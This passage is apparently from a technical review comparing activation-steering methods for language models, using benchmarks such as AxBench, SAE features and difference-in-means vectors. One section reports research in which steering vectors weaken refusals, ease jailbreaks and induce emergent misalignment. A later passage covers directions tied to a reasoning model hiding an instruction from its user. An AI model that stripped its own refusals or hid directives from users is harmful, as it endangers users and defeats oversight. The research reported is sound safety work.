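Yang and colleagues compared 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts and 72 contrast pairs for each. They measured eleven kinds of side effect, including changes in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusal. On average, side effects grew as the concept became more prominent. No activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than an instruction in the prompt without also doing more damage overall. This conclusion held for over 99.8% of weightings of the measures drawn uniformly at random.

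The three ratings behind the AxBench score, each from 0 to 2, give a good idea of the trade-off. The figures are changes from the unsteered Gemma 2 9B, and the other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish:

| Method | Concept, English | Relevance, English | Fluency, English | Relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | +1.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
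| Difference in means | +0.46 | −0.38 | −0.14 | −0.67 |
| SAE feature | +0.20 | −0.30 | −0.23 | −0.44 |
| Trained fixed vector (RePS) | +1.39 | −0.66 | −0.14 | −0.89 |
| Trained direction, strength varies by token (S-PSR) | +1.22 | −0.33 | −0.14 | −0.36 |

In English, difference in means lost almost as much relevance as it gained in concept expression. In the other languages, concept expression still rose (+0.54), but the replies were even less relevant to the question. The SAE feature lost a similar amount of relevance in English and had less than half the effect on concept expression, even though each concept had a matching feature because Yang and colleagues took their concepts from a list of SAE features. A decoder vector is also fixed, and there is no obvious reason for it to avoid this problem.

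The last two rows offer some evidence on whether fixed vectors cause the damage. RePS and S-PSR both use training and steer at layer 20, but S-PSR adjusts the strength at each token. It lost half as much relevance as RePS, with a slightly smaller gain in the concept. On Gemma 2 2B, however, S-PSR did worse than RePS on both relevance and concept in English, so varying the strength doesn't reliably fix the problem. Layer 20 is also 77% of the way through the 2B model, later than the middle layers where steering usually works best, so all the methods that steer there might do better on that model with a layer chosen for it.

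At low strengths, some vectors had the beneficial side effect of improving the 2B model's accuracy on MMLU. The improvement disappeared or became a loss when Yang and colleagues reversed the sign, so it depended on the direction and wouldn't have come from just any small disturbance. The concept vectors evidently contained something relevant to answering exam questions.

### Changes in style

A steered model can keep its benchmark scores and still write quite differently. Adarsh and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B on 11 datasets covering behaviours such as wealth seeking and a preference for immediate rewards. A judge model scored steered and unsteered replies from 0 to 2 on 15 aspects of style, including formality, ambiguity, depth of reasoning and use of evidence. Scores changed significantly in 424 of the 495 combinations of model, dataset and aspect. The steered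 replies were typically more ambiguous and contained more self-contradictions and metaphors.

Most datasets have hundreds of questions, so even a small change is statistically significant, and 424 measures how common the changes are rather than how large. The judge also agreed only moderately with a human annotator on most aspects. But perplexity would have missed many of the changes, because its correlation with every aspect was at most 0.38.

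Their remedy is a second vector. To correct formality, they take unsteered replies that the judge scored 2 for formality and others that it scored 0, and compute the difference in means, v_d. With v_b for the behaviour's vector, the edit is

h′ = h + αv_b + sβv_d

where s is +1 to add formality and −1 to remove it. The strength β is proportional to |α|, so the correction disappears when there is no steering. If v_d overlaps with v_b, the correction can weaken the behaviour, and one variant therefore subtracts the overlap first. For example, if v_b is (1, 0) and v_d is (0.6, 0.8), only (0, 0.8) remains. Another variant adds v_d at a different layer.

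Adarsh and colleagues tried this on six aspects and report that it reversed about 78% of the unintended changes and preserved the intended behaviour in about 93% of the replies. They count the behaviour as preserved if the model still prefers the same one of two answers, even if the effect is much weaker. They also corrected only replies that had moved from one end of the scale to the other. Some replies that extreme would probably move back after any further disturbance, and testing a random second vector would show how many.

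The sign s is hard to choose in practice because it depends on whether steering made that particular reply more or less formal. If steering always shifts formality the same way, one sign works for every reply. In that case, v_b and v_d, added at the same layer, are equivalent to a single better vector, and the original problem was a poor estimate. If steering makes some replies more formal and others less formal, no fixed correction can work, and the user would have to compare a steered and an unsteered reply before choosing the sign.

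### Effects on other behaviours and on safety

A vector can also change a behaviour that its source texts never mention. Raj steered each of the seven behaviours and measured the other six, at seven depths in all four models. If two vectors pointed in similar directions, adding one tended to increase the other behaviour too, but the rank correlation was only 0.29. The size of the angle was almost uncorrelated with the size of the side effect (0.04), so checking the angle is no substitute for measuring the other behaviour. Side effects were largest about 42% of the way through the network, where the average change was 0.036, compared with 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths. Three of the four models were easiest to steer close to that depth.

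The most serious side effect of steering is that it can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests. In 2026, Chen Xiong and co-authors found that vectors for harmless purposes, such as answering in JSON, made it easier for users to jailbreak models, or get around their safety training. Yuxiao Li and co-authors found the same for vectors from contrastive activation addition. Directions that aren't computed from contrast pairs can also weaken refusals, as Anton Korznikov and co-authors showed in 2025 with random vectors and SAE features.

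A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start to behave badly in unrelated areas, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector can also cause this more extreme kind of damage. They ran the same prompts through the original model and a version fine-tuned on insecure code, and averaged the difference in activations. They then added this average to the original model's activations without changing its weights.

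Across six open models and two sets of harmful requests, steering raised the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent from 0–4% to 11–62%. In every comparison, the steered model gave more such answers than the fine-tuned model the vector came from. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code produced no comparable increase, so the effect depends on the vector's content. At high steering strengths the rate fell again, but only because the text became incoherent. A low rate of harmful answers is therefore evidence of safety only if the replies are also readable.

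The vector in this experiment came from a model trained to do something unsafe, so the result doesn't show that a formality vector would have the same effect. The test is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. In the original work on emergent misalignment, models often still refused directly harmful requests but gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions. Both of Cao and colleagues' test sets consist of harmful requests, so the experiment mainly measured a loss of refusals.

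They recommend that safety tests cover the steered model as well as its weights, which is sensible but doesn't repair the damage. Others have proposed repairs. Asa Cooper Stickland and co-authors fine-tune the model's weights so that steering changes little on harmless inputs. Bruce Lee and co-authors add the vector only when the prompt's activations match a second, "condition" vector. This affects fewer prompts, but the vector still has its side effects whenever it is added.

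### From chat to agents

Researchers usually choose a steering strength in short conversations, but people also use models as agents, which call tools and work through a task over many turns. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared the two settings on six models. In some tests the vector suppressed refusals, and in others it induced the target behaviour. For each setting, Pinto increased the strength step by step, fitted an S-shaped curve to the response and read off the strength that produced half of the maximum effect. The units differ between models, so only the comparison within a row is meaningful:

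| Model and test | Half-effect strength, chat | Half-effect strength, agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, induce | 4.8 | 5.9 | +21% |
| OLMo 2 7B, suppress | 17.9 | 12.4 | −31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, suppress | 17.0 | 6.2 | −64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | −37% |
| Gemma 3 12B, induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | −38% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | no clear change |

Steering carried over to agents, and the fitted curves levelled off at nearly the same height in both settings, but the strength required changed. Three models needed less as agents, while Llama apparently needed more. The evidence for Llama is weaker because its increase becomes statistically unclear under a stricter rule for choosing the data points. Pinto excluded two further tests because the output had become incoherent or too similar to what a random vector produced.

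Testing at only one strength would misrepresent this change. Suppose that the effect at strength α is α⁴/(α⁴ + m⁴), where the half-effect strength m is 10 in chat and 6 as an agent. At a strength of 6, steering appears 4.4 times as effective in the agent as in chat, but at 20 the ratio is only 1.05. In Pinto's data for Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio for the inducing vector ranged from 10.1 down to 0.8, so someone who tested only one strength could have concluded either that agents amplify steering or that they weaken it.

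Shorter activations in agent prompts could explain part of the mismatch. They were 9 to 14% shorter in the five cases that Pinto checked, so the same vector turns them further. This would explain why most models needed less strength, but not why Llama was an exception. Pinto also tried computing the direction from agent prompts. On the one model tested, the half-effect strength was still lower for the agent than in chat in all 20 usable comparisons, and the gap widened for the inducing vector. The source texts alone therefore don't seem to cause the mismatch.

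Predicting the change in advance has not worked either. Pinto tested two predictors on four models, logit-lens accuracy and sensitivity to perturbations, although Billa had proposed them only for predicting success within one setting. Their mean errors were 69 and 3.0 units of strength, compared with 9.4 for guessing the average change for every model. Pinto's own predictor had an error of only 0.3 on those models but got the sign wrong on Gemma 3 12B, the next model it was tried on. For now, the only dependable method is to repeat the search over strengths in the setting where the model will run.

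## Directions and autoencoder features compared by measurement

A researcher whose model has a published SAE can steer with the decoder vector of one feature or with a direction computed from her own texts. The edit is the same, so the two methods are easy to compare, but the published results conflict. Difference in means did better in the largest study, SAE features did better on at least some tasks in several smaller ones, and a plain instruction in the prompt often beats both.

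### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark behind many of the later comparisons. It covers layers 10 and 20 of the 2B instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B one. For each layer, it uses 500 concepts drawn from the labels of Gemma Scope features. Every concept therefore describes some SAE feature, which ought to favour the SAE.

The supervised methods learn each concept from 144 texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 of them by answering ordinary instructions and working the concept into each answer. The other 72 are Gemma's replies to other instructions, with no concept added, and all 500 concepts share them. Each generated text cost less than $0.00006, so the data for one concept cost under a cent.

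To test steering, Wu and colleagues ran the steered model on ten general instructions per concept at several strengths. They chose the best strength on five instructions and scored the replies to the other five. The score is the harmonic mean of a judge model's ratings for concept, instruction and fluency, so a reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores

3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5

A fluent reply that is full of the concept but ignores the question gets 2 for the concept, 0 for answering the question and 2 for fluency. The ordinary average of these ratings is 1.33, but their harmonic mean is 0, so average scores on AxBench look low. If a fifth of the replies got 2, 1 and 1, which gives 1.2, and all the others had at least one zero, the average would be 0.24.

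A separate test measures detection, which is how well a method separates texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. Some of the negative texts are deliberately hard, because they use a related word in a different sense. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages over the four places, except that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights only for the 2B model:

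| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trains small edits to activations) | 0.741 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA (trains small additions to the weights) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
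| SAE feature chosen with the 144 texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.912 |

Difference in means did better than the SAE feature, though not by much. In concept-by-concept comparisons, its win rate was 58.7%, where 50% would be a tie. Most of the gap comes from the shallower layer of each model, where difference in means scored 0.297 and 0.322 and the SAE feature scored 0.177 and 0.191. Neither method steers well about three quarters of the way through the network, where difference in means scored 0.178 and 0.158 and the SAE feature scored 0.151 and 0.140.

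How well a method detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers. In the two SAE rows, choosing the feature that best separates the 144 texts raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so the published labels evidently describe many features badly. That choice did not improve steering. The linear probe is a clearer example because it was nearly the best detector but one of the worst steering methods.

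The low scores for PCA are weak evidence about eigenvector methods in general. Wu and colleagues took the first principal component of the centred positive activations, the direction in which texts about the concept differ most from one another. They paired activations at random for linear artificial tomography, so about half of the differences are between two activations of the same class and contain no information about the concept.

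Difference in means was also at a disadvantage, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts and Gemma wrote the negative ones. The vector therefore contains the difference between the two models' writing as well as the concept. The texts also differ in genre. For a programming concept, the positive texts answer programming questions, while about 85% of the negative ones don't. Both differences can help with detection, at least on the easier negatives, but they add nothing useful to the steering vector. Subtracting the average of all 500 concept vectors from each one would remove whatever they share, and this would be easy to test. Xenos and colleagues' score for difference in means on Gemma 2 9B was about 50% higher than the better figure here, although they chose the steering strength using the test prompts.

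### Supervised steering vectors and ReFT-r1

Two methods in the table train a vector by gradient descent without an SAE. The supervised steering vector starts from the loss that people use for fine-tuning, but leaves the model's weights alone. It adds one vector w to the activation at every token and adjusts w to make the positive replies more likely:

L = −Σ_t log P(y_t | prompt, earlier tokens; h + w)

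Here y_t is the t-th token of a reply that contains the concept. In Gemma 2 9B, training adjusts only the 3,584 numbers in w. The low score of 0.026 is surprising, because w is trained directly for its effect on the output, whereas a difference in means only describes how activations differ between two sets of texts. Training a fixed vector can work, since RePS, the trained vector in Yang and colleagues' comparison, raised the concept rating far more than difference in means did. The low score is therefore more likely due to this training recipe than to the idea of training a vector. Most tokens in a reply may have little to do with the concept, in which case training could lower the loss a good deal just by making the model imitate GPT-4o-mini's style.

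ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, makes the same vector do the detecting and the steering. It reads each token, turns the readings into a strength, and adds the vector at that strength:

1. The reading at token i is a_i = max(0, h_i·w).
2. The strength s is the average of the k largest readings in the text.
3. Every activation becomes h_i + s·w.
4. The loss is the one above, computed with these edited activations, plus λ times the sum of the readings outside the top k.

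With k = 2 and readings of 8, 6, 1, 0 and 0, the strength is 7 and the penalty is λ × 1. The penalty pushes w towards a direction whose readings are high on a few tokens and near zero elsewhere, much as sparsity does in an SAE. The language-modelling loss pushes w towards a direction that makes the model write about the concept. After training, the user scales w to length one and adds αw as with any other direction.

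ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as difference in means and fairly close to LoRA. Its score fell from 0.630 at layer 20 of the 9B model to 0.401 at layer 31, while the score of LoReFT, which also edits activations, hardly fell.

A later result suggests that trained additions can get even closer to LoRA. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports AxBench scores on Gemma 2 2B of 0.867 for a "shift adapter" and 0.914 for a LoRA, a difference of 0.047 over the 500 concepts (interval 0.021 to 0.072). Wu and colleagues' LoRA had scored only about 0.64 on that model, so a LoRA baseline's score evidently depends a great deal on how it is trained.

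### Better labels and better features

SAE researchers have answered AxBench mainly by questioning which features it tested. Dana Arad and co-authors argued in 2025 that SAEs steer well if features are chosen by their effect on the output. Features are usually labeled by the texts that activate them, but a feature that activates on mentions of baseball won't necessarily make the model write about baseball.

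Jørgensen and Hansen made the fullest reply in May 2026, and they call it a partial rebuttal. They replaced the automatic labels with labels from data. Their texts are posts and comments from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". A feature counts as active on a text if it is active on more than a certain share of the tokens. For each feature and tag, they then compute a calibrated F1 score, which works out to

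score = 2·TPR / (2·TPR + FNR + ((1 − π₀)/π₀)·FPR)

TPR is the share of posts with the tag on which the feature is active, FNR is the share it misses, and FPR is the share of other posts on which it is active. π₀ is the tag's assumed frequency, regardless of its real frequency in the forum. Jørgensen and Hansen chose 0.001, and at that value even a small FPR lowers the score sharply. A feature that is active on 90% of baseball posts and 1% of others scores 0.15, while one that is active on 60% of baseball posts and 0.01% of others scores 0.71.

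Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma 2 9B by fixing the feature's value at every token, with 20 instructions per feature. They used some of the instructions to choose the value and the rest for scoring. For several forums, the average score came close to AxBench's LoRA score and was far above what Wu and colleagues had found for SAEs, though prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their published labels. These scored about as badly as in the original study, so a more lenient test can't explain the whole improvement.

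The pipeline also included an output score similar to that of Arad and co-authors, but removing it made only a modest difference. This is surprising because the remaining steps select features purely by how well they detect a topic, and selecting features that way did not improve steering in AxBench. The different ways of measuring detection may explain this. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues used a feature's highest activation on any token, so a single word can produce a high score. Jørgensen and Hansen instead require the feature to be active across a share of the text, which probably favours features for a whole topic over features for a word.

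The two studies probably did not run the same test. Wu and colleagues fixed 500 concepts and then measured how well each method could steer towards them. Jørgensen and Hansen started from a pool of features and tags and kept the combinations that matched well. Suppose that a tenth of all concepts have a good feature, which scores 0.6, and the rest have a poor one, which scores 0.1. The average over a fixed list is then 0.15, and the average over the matches is 0.6. Both averages would be correct, but the second is relevant to somebody who wants to know whether SAE features can control a model at all, while the first is relevant to a researcher who needs a formality vector, because she can't switch to a concept that has a better feature.

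The tags are also easier concepts than the published labels. Prompting scored higher with the tags too, possibly because the model understood the simpler labels better. LoRA might also have improved, but Jørgensen and Hansen took its score from AxBench and didn't train one on their tags. Still, easier concepts may not explain all of the improvement in steering. The gap between steering and prompting on the concept rating almost closed, which easier concepts alone would not obviously cause. The selected features also steered better than random features when they were given back their published labels.

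They adjusted the settings by hand, using results from layer 32 and seven of the forums. The method also worked on layer 17 and the other four forums, which they had not used for the adjustments. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and recommend it more for research than for products.

### Reasoning features and opening words

Xie compared steering with single SAE features to steering with the difference in means on school mathematics, and the SAE features usually worked better. To find a feature, Xie ran the base Gemma 2 models on problems with and without eight worked examples before them, and listed the most active features at the last token of each prompt. Xie then removed the features that appeared in both lists and steered with one of the rest. Xie computed the difference in means from the same two kinds of prompt.

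Adding a strong SAE feature at every token made the model repeat a word, as in "Since Since Since". Xie therefore let the strength decay as the reply went on:

α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 at the first token, 119 at the second, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth. The feature acts almost entirely on how the reply begins. So Xie also tried simply putting the opening word that each vector tended to produce into the prompt. The figures are percentages of replies with the right answer anywhere in the text:

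| Model and test | Unsteered | Mean difference | Its opening word | SAE feature | Its opening word | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GSM8K | 5.8 | 13.0 | 16.4 | 18.9 | 18.4 | 27.3 |
| 2B, ASDiv | 49.2 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 56.0 | 56.3 | 60.9 |
| 2B, MAWPS | 56.4 | 58.2 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.7 | 79.7 |
| 2B, SVAMP | 39.7 | 42.2 | 42.3 | 43.5 | 44.2 | 48.5 |
| 9B, GSM8K | 22.4 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 52.2 | 51.6 | 69.7 |
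| 9B, ASDiv | 73.1 | 74.7 | 73.6 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| 9B, MAWPS | 80.8 | 82.9 | 83.3 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 95.3 |
| 9B, SVAMP | 64.7 | 56.0 | 57.4 | 70.8 | 68.3 | 80.6 |

The SAE feature led in seven of the eight comparisons. But in the 2B model, it behaved like the word "Since" and the mean difference behaved like "If". In the 9B model, they behaved like "to" and "First", respectively. The comparisons were therefore largely between opening words. They are evidence that "Since" is a good way to start a solution, but much weaker evidence about which kind of vector represents reasoning better.

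The tuning probably helped the SAE as well. Its GSM8K and SVAMP scores on the 9B model come from different values of k, each the best that Xie reports for that benchmark, and Xie describes no such search for the mean difference. In Li and colleagues' mathematics results, an eigenvector of activation differences did about as well as an SAE feature, so there is no clear winner there either.

In Xie's formatting tests, the better method depended on the instruction. The mean difference produced valid JSON in 97.6% of replies, compared with 43.9% for the best SAE feature. The mean difference also did better on lower case (95.6% to 92.2%), but the SAE feature did better on upper case (81.6% to 65.5%). The two were about equal at making the model answer in another language. For requests to include a particular word, the same features were active with and without the instruction, so Xie found no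 feature to steer with.

The features' labels did not reliably predict their effects. The feature that worked for upper case had a label about rules and restrictions in user agreements, so searching the published descriptions for "uppercase" would not have found it. One that worked for lower case had a label about audio production. Of the three features whose labels fit JSON, one produced no valid JSON.

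### Five constructions from the same activations

Ye and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison in one respect, because every method in it starts from the same source activations. For the SAE, they encoded the activations from the positive prompts, listed the features that were active throughout the set, tried the decoder vector of each, and kept the one that steered best. These are the success rates on Gemma 2 9B for activations from the last token of the prompt:

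| Construction | Uses negative texts | Persona or style | Mentioning a thing | Nonsense | Refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of positive activations | no | 0.410 | 0.049 | 0.214 | 0.150 | 0.206 |
| Principal component of positives | no | 0.676 | 0.325 | 0.243 | 0.475 | 0.430 |
| SAE feature | no | 0.833 | 0.761 | 0.629 | 0.588 | 0.702 |
| Difference in means | yes | 0.934 | 0.709 | 0.886 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
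| Principal component of differences | yes | 0.963 | 0.765 | 0.943 | 0.637 | 0.827 |

The SAE feature worked better than difference in means for making the model mention things such as cats and coffee. It also did slightly better on refusal, though that category has only one target, with 80 questions. It did worse on personas and nonsense. One possible explanation is that an SAE tends to have a feature for coffee but none for answering wrongly on purpose, which may take several features.

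The more useful comparison is among the methods that use no negative texts. The plain average of positive activations scored 0.206, and the SAE feature scored 0.702. The average includes everything the prompts share, while the SAE has already separated the unrelated content into other features. The SAE also had an advantage because Ye and colleagues tried several features on the test questions and reported the best, but that selection is unlikely to account for a gap of 0.5.

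Negative texts are cheap, though, and once the researcher has them the advantage is gone.

### Hundreds of features at once

Most of these studies steer with one feature. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) works with methods that use a hundred or more. These methods rank the features on contrasting texts, as the Qwen Team's contrastive method does, and add up the decoder vectors of the top k, each weighted by the feature's average value. The resulting vector is closer to a filtered difference in means than to a single interpretable feature.

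Liu and colleagues doubt that the k top-ranked features are the best set. An SAE often splits one concept into several features, so positive sentiment might become separate features for praising food and praising films. Some of these may rank low because they are rarely active in the researcher's texts, even though their decoder vectors point in much the same direction as those of the top features. Neighbour-integrated selection goes down the ranking and, for each feature it accepts, also adds the features with the most similar decoder vectors from a larger pool, until it has k features. It multiplies a neighbour's weight by its highest cosine similarity to an accepted feature, so a weight of 4 at a similarity of 0.7 becomes 2.8.

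They tested four existing ranking rules, with and without neighbours, on two base models. In the knowledge task the prompt contradicts what the model remembers. The figures are percentages of successful replies, averaged over five random seeds:

| Method | Llama 2 7B, knowledge | Llama 2 7B, sentiment | Llama 2 7B, detoxification | Gemma 2 2B, knowledge | Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | Gemma 2 2B, detoxification |
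|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 38.1 | 38.2 | 62.8 | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Difference in means | 63.6 | 45.0 | 67.9 | 60.3 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
| Linear probe | 65.4 | 47.6 | 71.4 | 42.4 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
| SAE features, worst ranking rule | 68.5 | 45.1 | 72.3 | 58.5 | 44.4 | 71.3 |
| SAE features, best ranking rule | 70.0 | 65.6 | 80.8 | 59.8 | 50.0 | 73.8 |
| Best result with neighbours | 71.3 | 66.9 | 85.3 | 60.1 | 50.5 | 75.5 |

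Even the worst ranking rule matched or beat difference in means on five of the six tasks. The exception was knowledge conflicts on Gemma, where difference in means scored slightly higher than every ranking rule, even with neighbours added. Adding neighbours improved scores in all 24 comparisons, but by only 1.4 points on average. The choice of ranking rule matters far more. For sentiment on Llama, the best and worst rules differed by 20 points.

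Some of the gains came with worse text. The rule that ranks features by their mean difference reached 59.7% on Llama's sentiment task, but its fluency score was 3.98, compared with 4.37 for difference in means. Stronger steering could have caused both the higher score and the lower fluency, but it doesn't explain the result of the best rule, which ranks features by mutual information with the behaviour and reached 65.6% at a fluency of 4.26. Liu and colleagues replaced half of the top 100 features with random ones of slightly lower rank, repeated this 32 times and found that some of the mixed sets did better than the original. This is weak evidence for the neighbour idea, because the best of 32 draws would often look better by luck.

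### Steered models and human judgments

A judge model can tell whether a reply mentions coffee, but it can't tell whether steering changes how the model views a question in the same way that an instruction changes how a person views it. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 46 round objects, of which 25 are manufactured and 21 are fruits or vegetables. The model sees one object and has to choose which of two others is more similar to it, either in size or in kind. For example, an orange is more similar to a pumpkin in kind but to a tennis ball in size.

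They collected 2,500 such choices for each method and used them to make a two-dimensional map that places objects close together if the model often judged them similar. They then rotated, shifted and scaled the map to fit one made from human choices, and measured how much of the human map it explained. They tested methods including prompts, difference in means and SAE features on Gemma 2 9B and 27B and Qwen2.5 14B.

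Prompting beat the methods that edit activations in both accuracy and agreement with people. But agreement on size was poor under every method, even where accuracy reached human level. Without a hint about size or kind, the models judged mostly by kind. A steering vector for size therefore has to overcome that preference as well as supply the concept of size, which may be harder than making a reply mention coffee.

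### Why the results disagree

The results of these comparisons probably depend most on where the concepts come from. A topic that the SAE demonstrably represents gives a good feature, as in Jørgensen and Hansen's study. Concepts from an arbitrary list of automatic labels often don't, and neither does a behaviour such as deliberate nonsense. Difference in means depends less on the source of the concept, because anyone who can write example texts for it can compute a vector.

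"The SAE feature" also means something different in each study. It can be the feature with the matching label, whichever of several candidates scored best on the test questions, or a weighted sum of hundreds of features. AxBench tested one SAE feature per concept. Ye and colleagues tested every suitable feature but only one difference-in-means vector per layer.

The steering strength of an SAE feature needs careful tuning, and some studies tuned it more thoroughly than others. AxBench chose it using five instructions, which makes the choice noisy. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the strength a feature needs from how close its decoder vector is to others in the SAE. The rank correlation was at most about 0.55 in absolute value on Gemma 2 and 0.27 on Llama 3.1 8B, so the prediction could narrow the search for a strength but can't replace it.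 The prediction was also weaker in deep layers, where features needed more strength than the experiment allowed for. Xie steered about three quarters of the way through the network, as did Wu and colleagues in half of their tests.

Changing the judge can shift absolute scores more than changing the method does, so it is best not to compare scores from different judges. When Ye and colleagues scored the same replies with Gemma 3 27B instead of a Qwen model, the success rate on Gemma rose from 0.586 to 0.879 for prompt-only vectors and from 0.281 to 0.685 for averaged answers. Prompt-only vectors scored higher under both judges. Jørgensen and Hansen found that AxBench's judge gave a 0 to some replies that plainly matched the concept. In a small trial, Danish students were more generous than the judge on some ratings, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method.

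Finally, the results depend on the model. Difference in means did worse than Xie's SAE feature on GSM8K in the 2B model but better in the 9B model, and in Liu and colleagues' tests it did relatively better on Gemma than on Llama. A method's lead of a few points in one model is therefore weak evidence that it will lead in another.

When two methods steer about equally well, the choice between them may depend on how much work each requires. Synthetic data has weakened one argument for SAEs, that a single SAE covers thousands of concepts at once. At AxBench's prices, generating 144 texts for each of 16,384 concepts would cost less than $142. Wu and colleagues released collections of difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 vectors on the scale of an SAE, though these cover only concepts that somebody thought to list.

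| Approach | Labelled texts | Training compute | Work for each new concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | none | none | write the instruction |
| Difference in means | usually 50 to a few hundred of each kind | none, only one run per text | collect texts, average, choose layer and strength |
| SAE feature found by its label | none | none with a published SAE, otherwise about a day on eight TPUs for one wide SAE | search the labels, test several features, tune the strength of each |
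| SAE feature found from texts | the same as difference in means, or one large tagged collection | the same as the row above | rank the features, test the best ones, tune the strength |
| ReFT-r1 | 72 of each kind in AxBench | gradient descent through the model for every concept | collect texts, train a vector, choose the strength |
| LoRA | examples that show the concept | gradient descent through the model for every concept, with more parameters | collect texts, train and store an adapter |

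## Finding out what a direction contains

A difference in means is easy to compute, but the result is a few thousand numbers with no description of what they represent. Researchers name it after the texts they used, so one who collected formal and casual replies will call the result a formality direction, even if it mostly reflects the length of the replies. She can check the name in four ways using only the model. If the model has an SAE, she can learn more from that, but the obvious approach, encoding the direction directly, gives misleading results.

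### The words that a direction favours

The quickest check applies the logit lens to the direction. The researcher passes v through the model's final normalisation and then through W_U, the matrix that produces the next-token scores:

token scores = norm(v) · W_U

She then reads the tokens with the highest scores, which takes seconds.

Xenos and colleagues did this for two concepts. For surprise, the top three tokens of the difference in means were "wow", "trembling" and "prelude", which roughly fit the concept. For programming with dates, they were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", whereas the vector from contrastive covariance steering gave pieces of code such as "=datetime" and ".strftime". Top tokens as unrelated to the concept as "negotiations" is to date code are a reason to recheck the texts used to compute the direction.

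The lowest-scoring tokens show what subtracting the vector would favour. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines two directions for hiding an instruction from the user. Their lowest-scoring tokens included "System" and tokens about following instructions strictly. The directions seem to encode reference to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) rather than the goal the model was hiding.

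A direction can be meaningful even if projecting it onto the output vocabulary gives a meaningless list. The projection assumes that a middle layer uses the same coordinates as the output vocabulary, and the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls this the method's primary limitation. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), a vector from a model fine-tuned to behave safely gave words for caution in several languages, but vectors for other tasks gave nothing readable. *SV-Detect* (2026), which computes directions for machine-written text, got fragments such as "ermanent" and "ebted" and warns that readings from any single layer are noisy.

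Two papers seem to disagree about how much this matters. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes function vectors, which make a model carry out a task. These vectors can steer even though the projection does not reveal what they do. But in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), Billa found that a logit-lens measure predicted which concepts could be steered, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. The measure depends on whether the direction gives a high score to a target token, so it may work well for concepts with an obvious word and less well for formality, which has no single word, or for tasks whose answer changes with every prompt.

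### Texts, known directions and unrelated prompts

The second check is to run the unsteered model on a large, varied collection of texts, compute v·h at every token, and read the passages with the highest values. This can expose a confound. With the earlier direction 0.6F + 0.8L, a rambling casual text with 1 unit of formality and 12 of length scores 10.2, while a short formal note with 9 units of formality and 1 of length scores 6.2, so the top of the list would be full of long texts. It is best to leave out the first token of each text, because its unusual activation can dominate the ranking. It also helps to read some passages from the middle of the ranking.

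This check shows what makes the model's activations align with v, which may differ from what v makes the model write. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, in which one SAE feature is active on the names of months, but adding its decoder vector makes the model write the digits of years. The feature is active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next.

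The third check is to compute the cosine similarity between v and directions the researcher already has, such as those for length, sentiment or topic. In 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.3 is far from chance, although the shared component accounts for only 9% of v's squared length. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares directions for 21 languages in this way and finds that languages in the same family, such as the Romance languages, have similar directions.

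The choice of negative texts also affects the cosines. Suppose three languages are equally different from one another, and each direction is one language's average activation minus the average of the other two. The three directions then sum to zero, and each pair has a cosine of −0.5, although no language is the opposite of another. Comparing a direction with known ones also can't reveal anything missing from the researcher's collection, and a known direction may itself have the wrong name.

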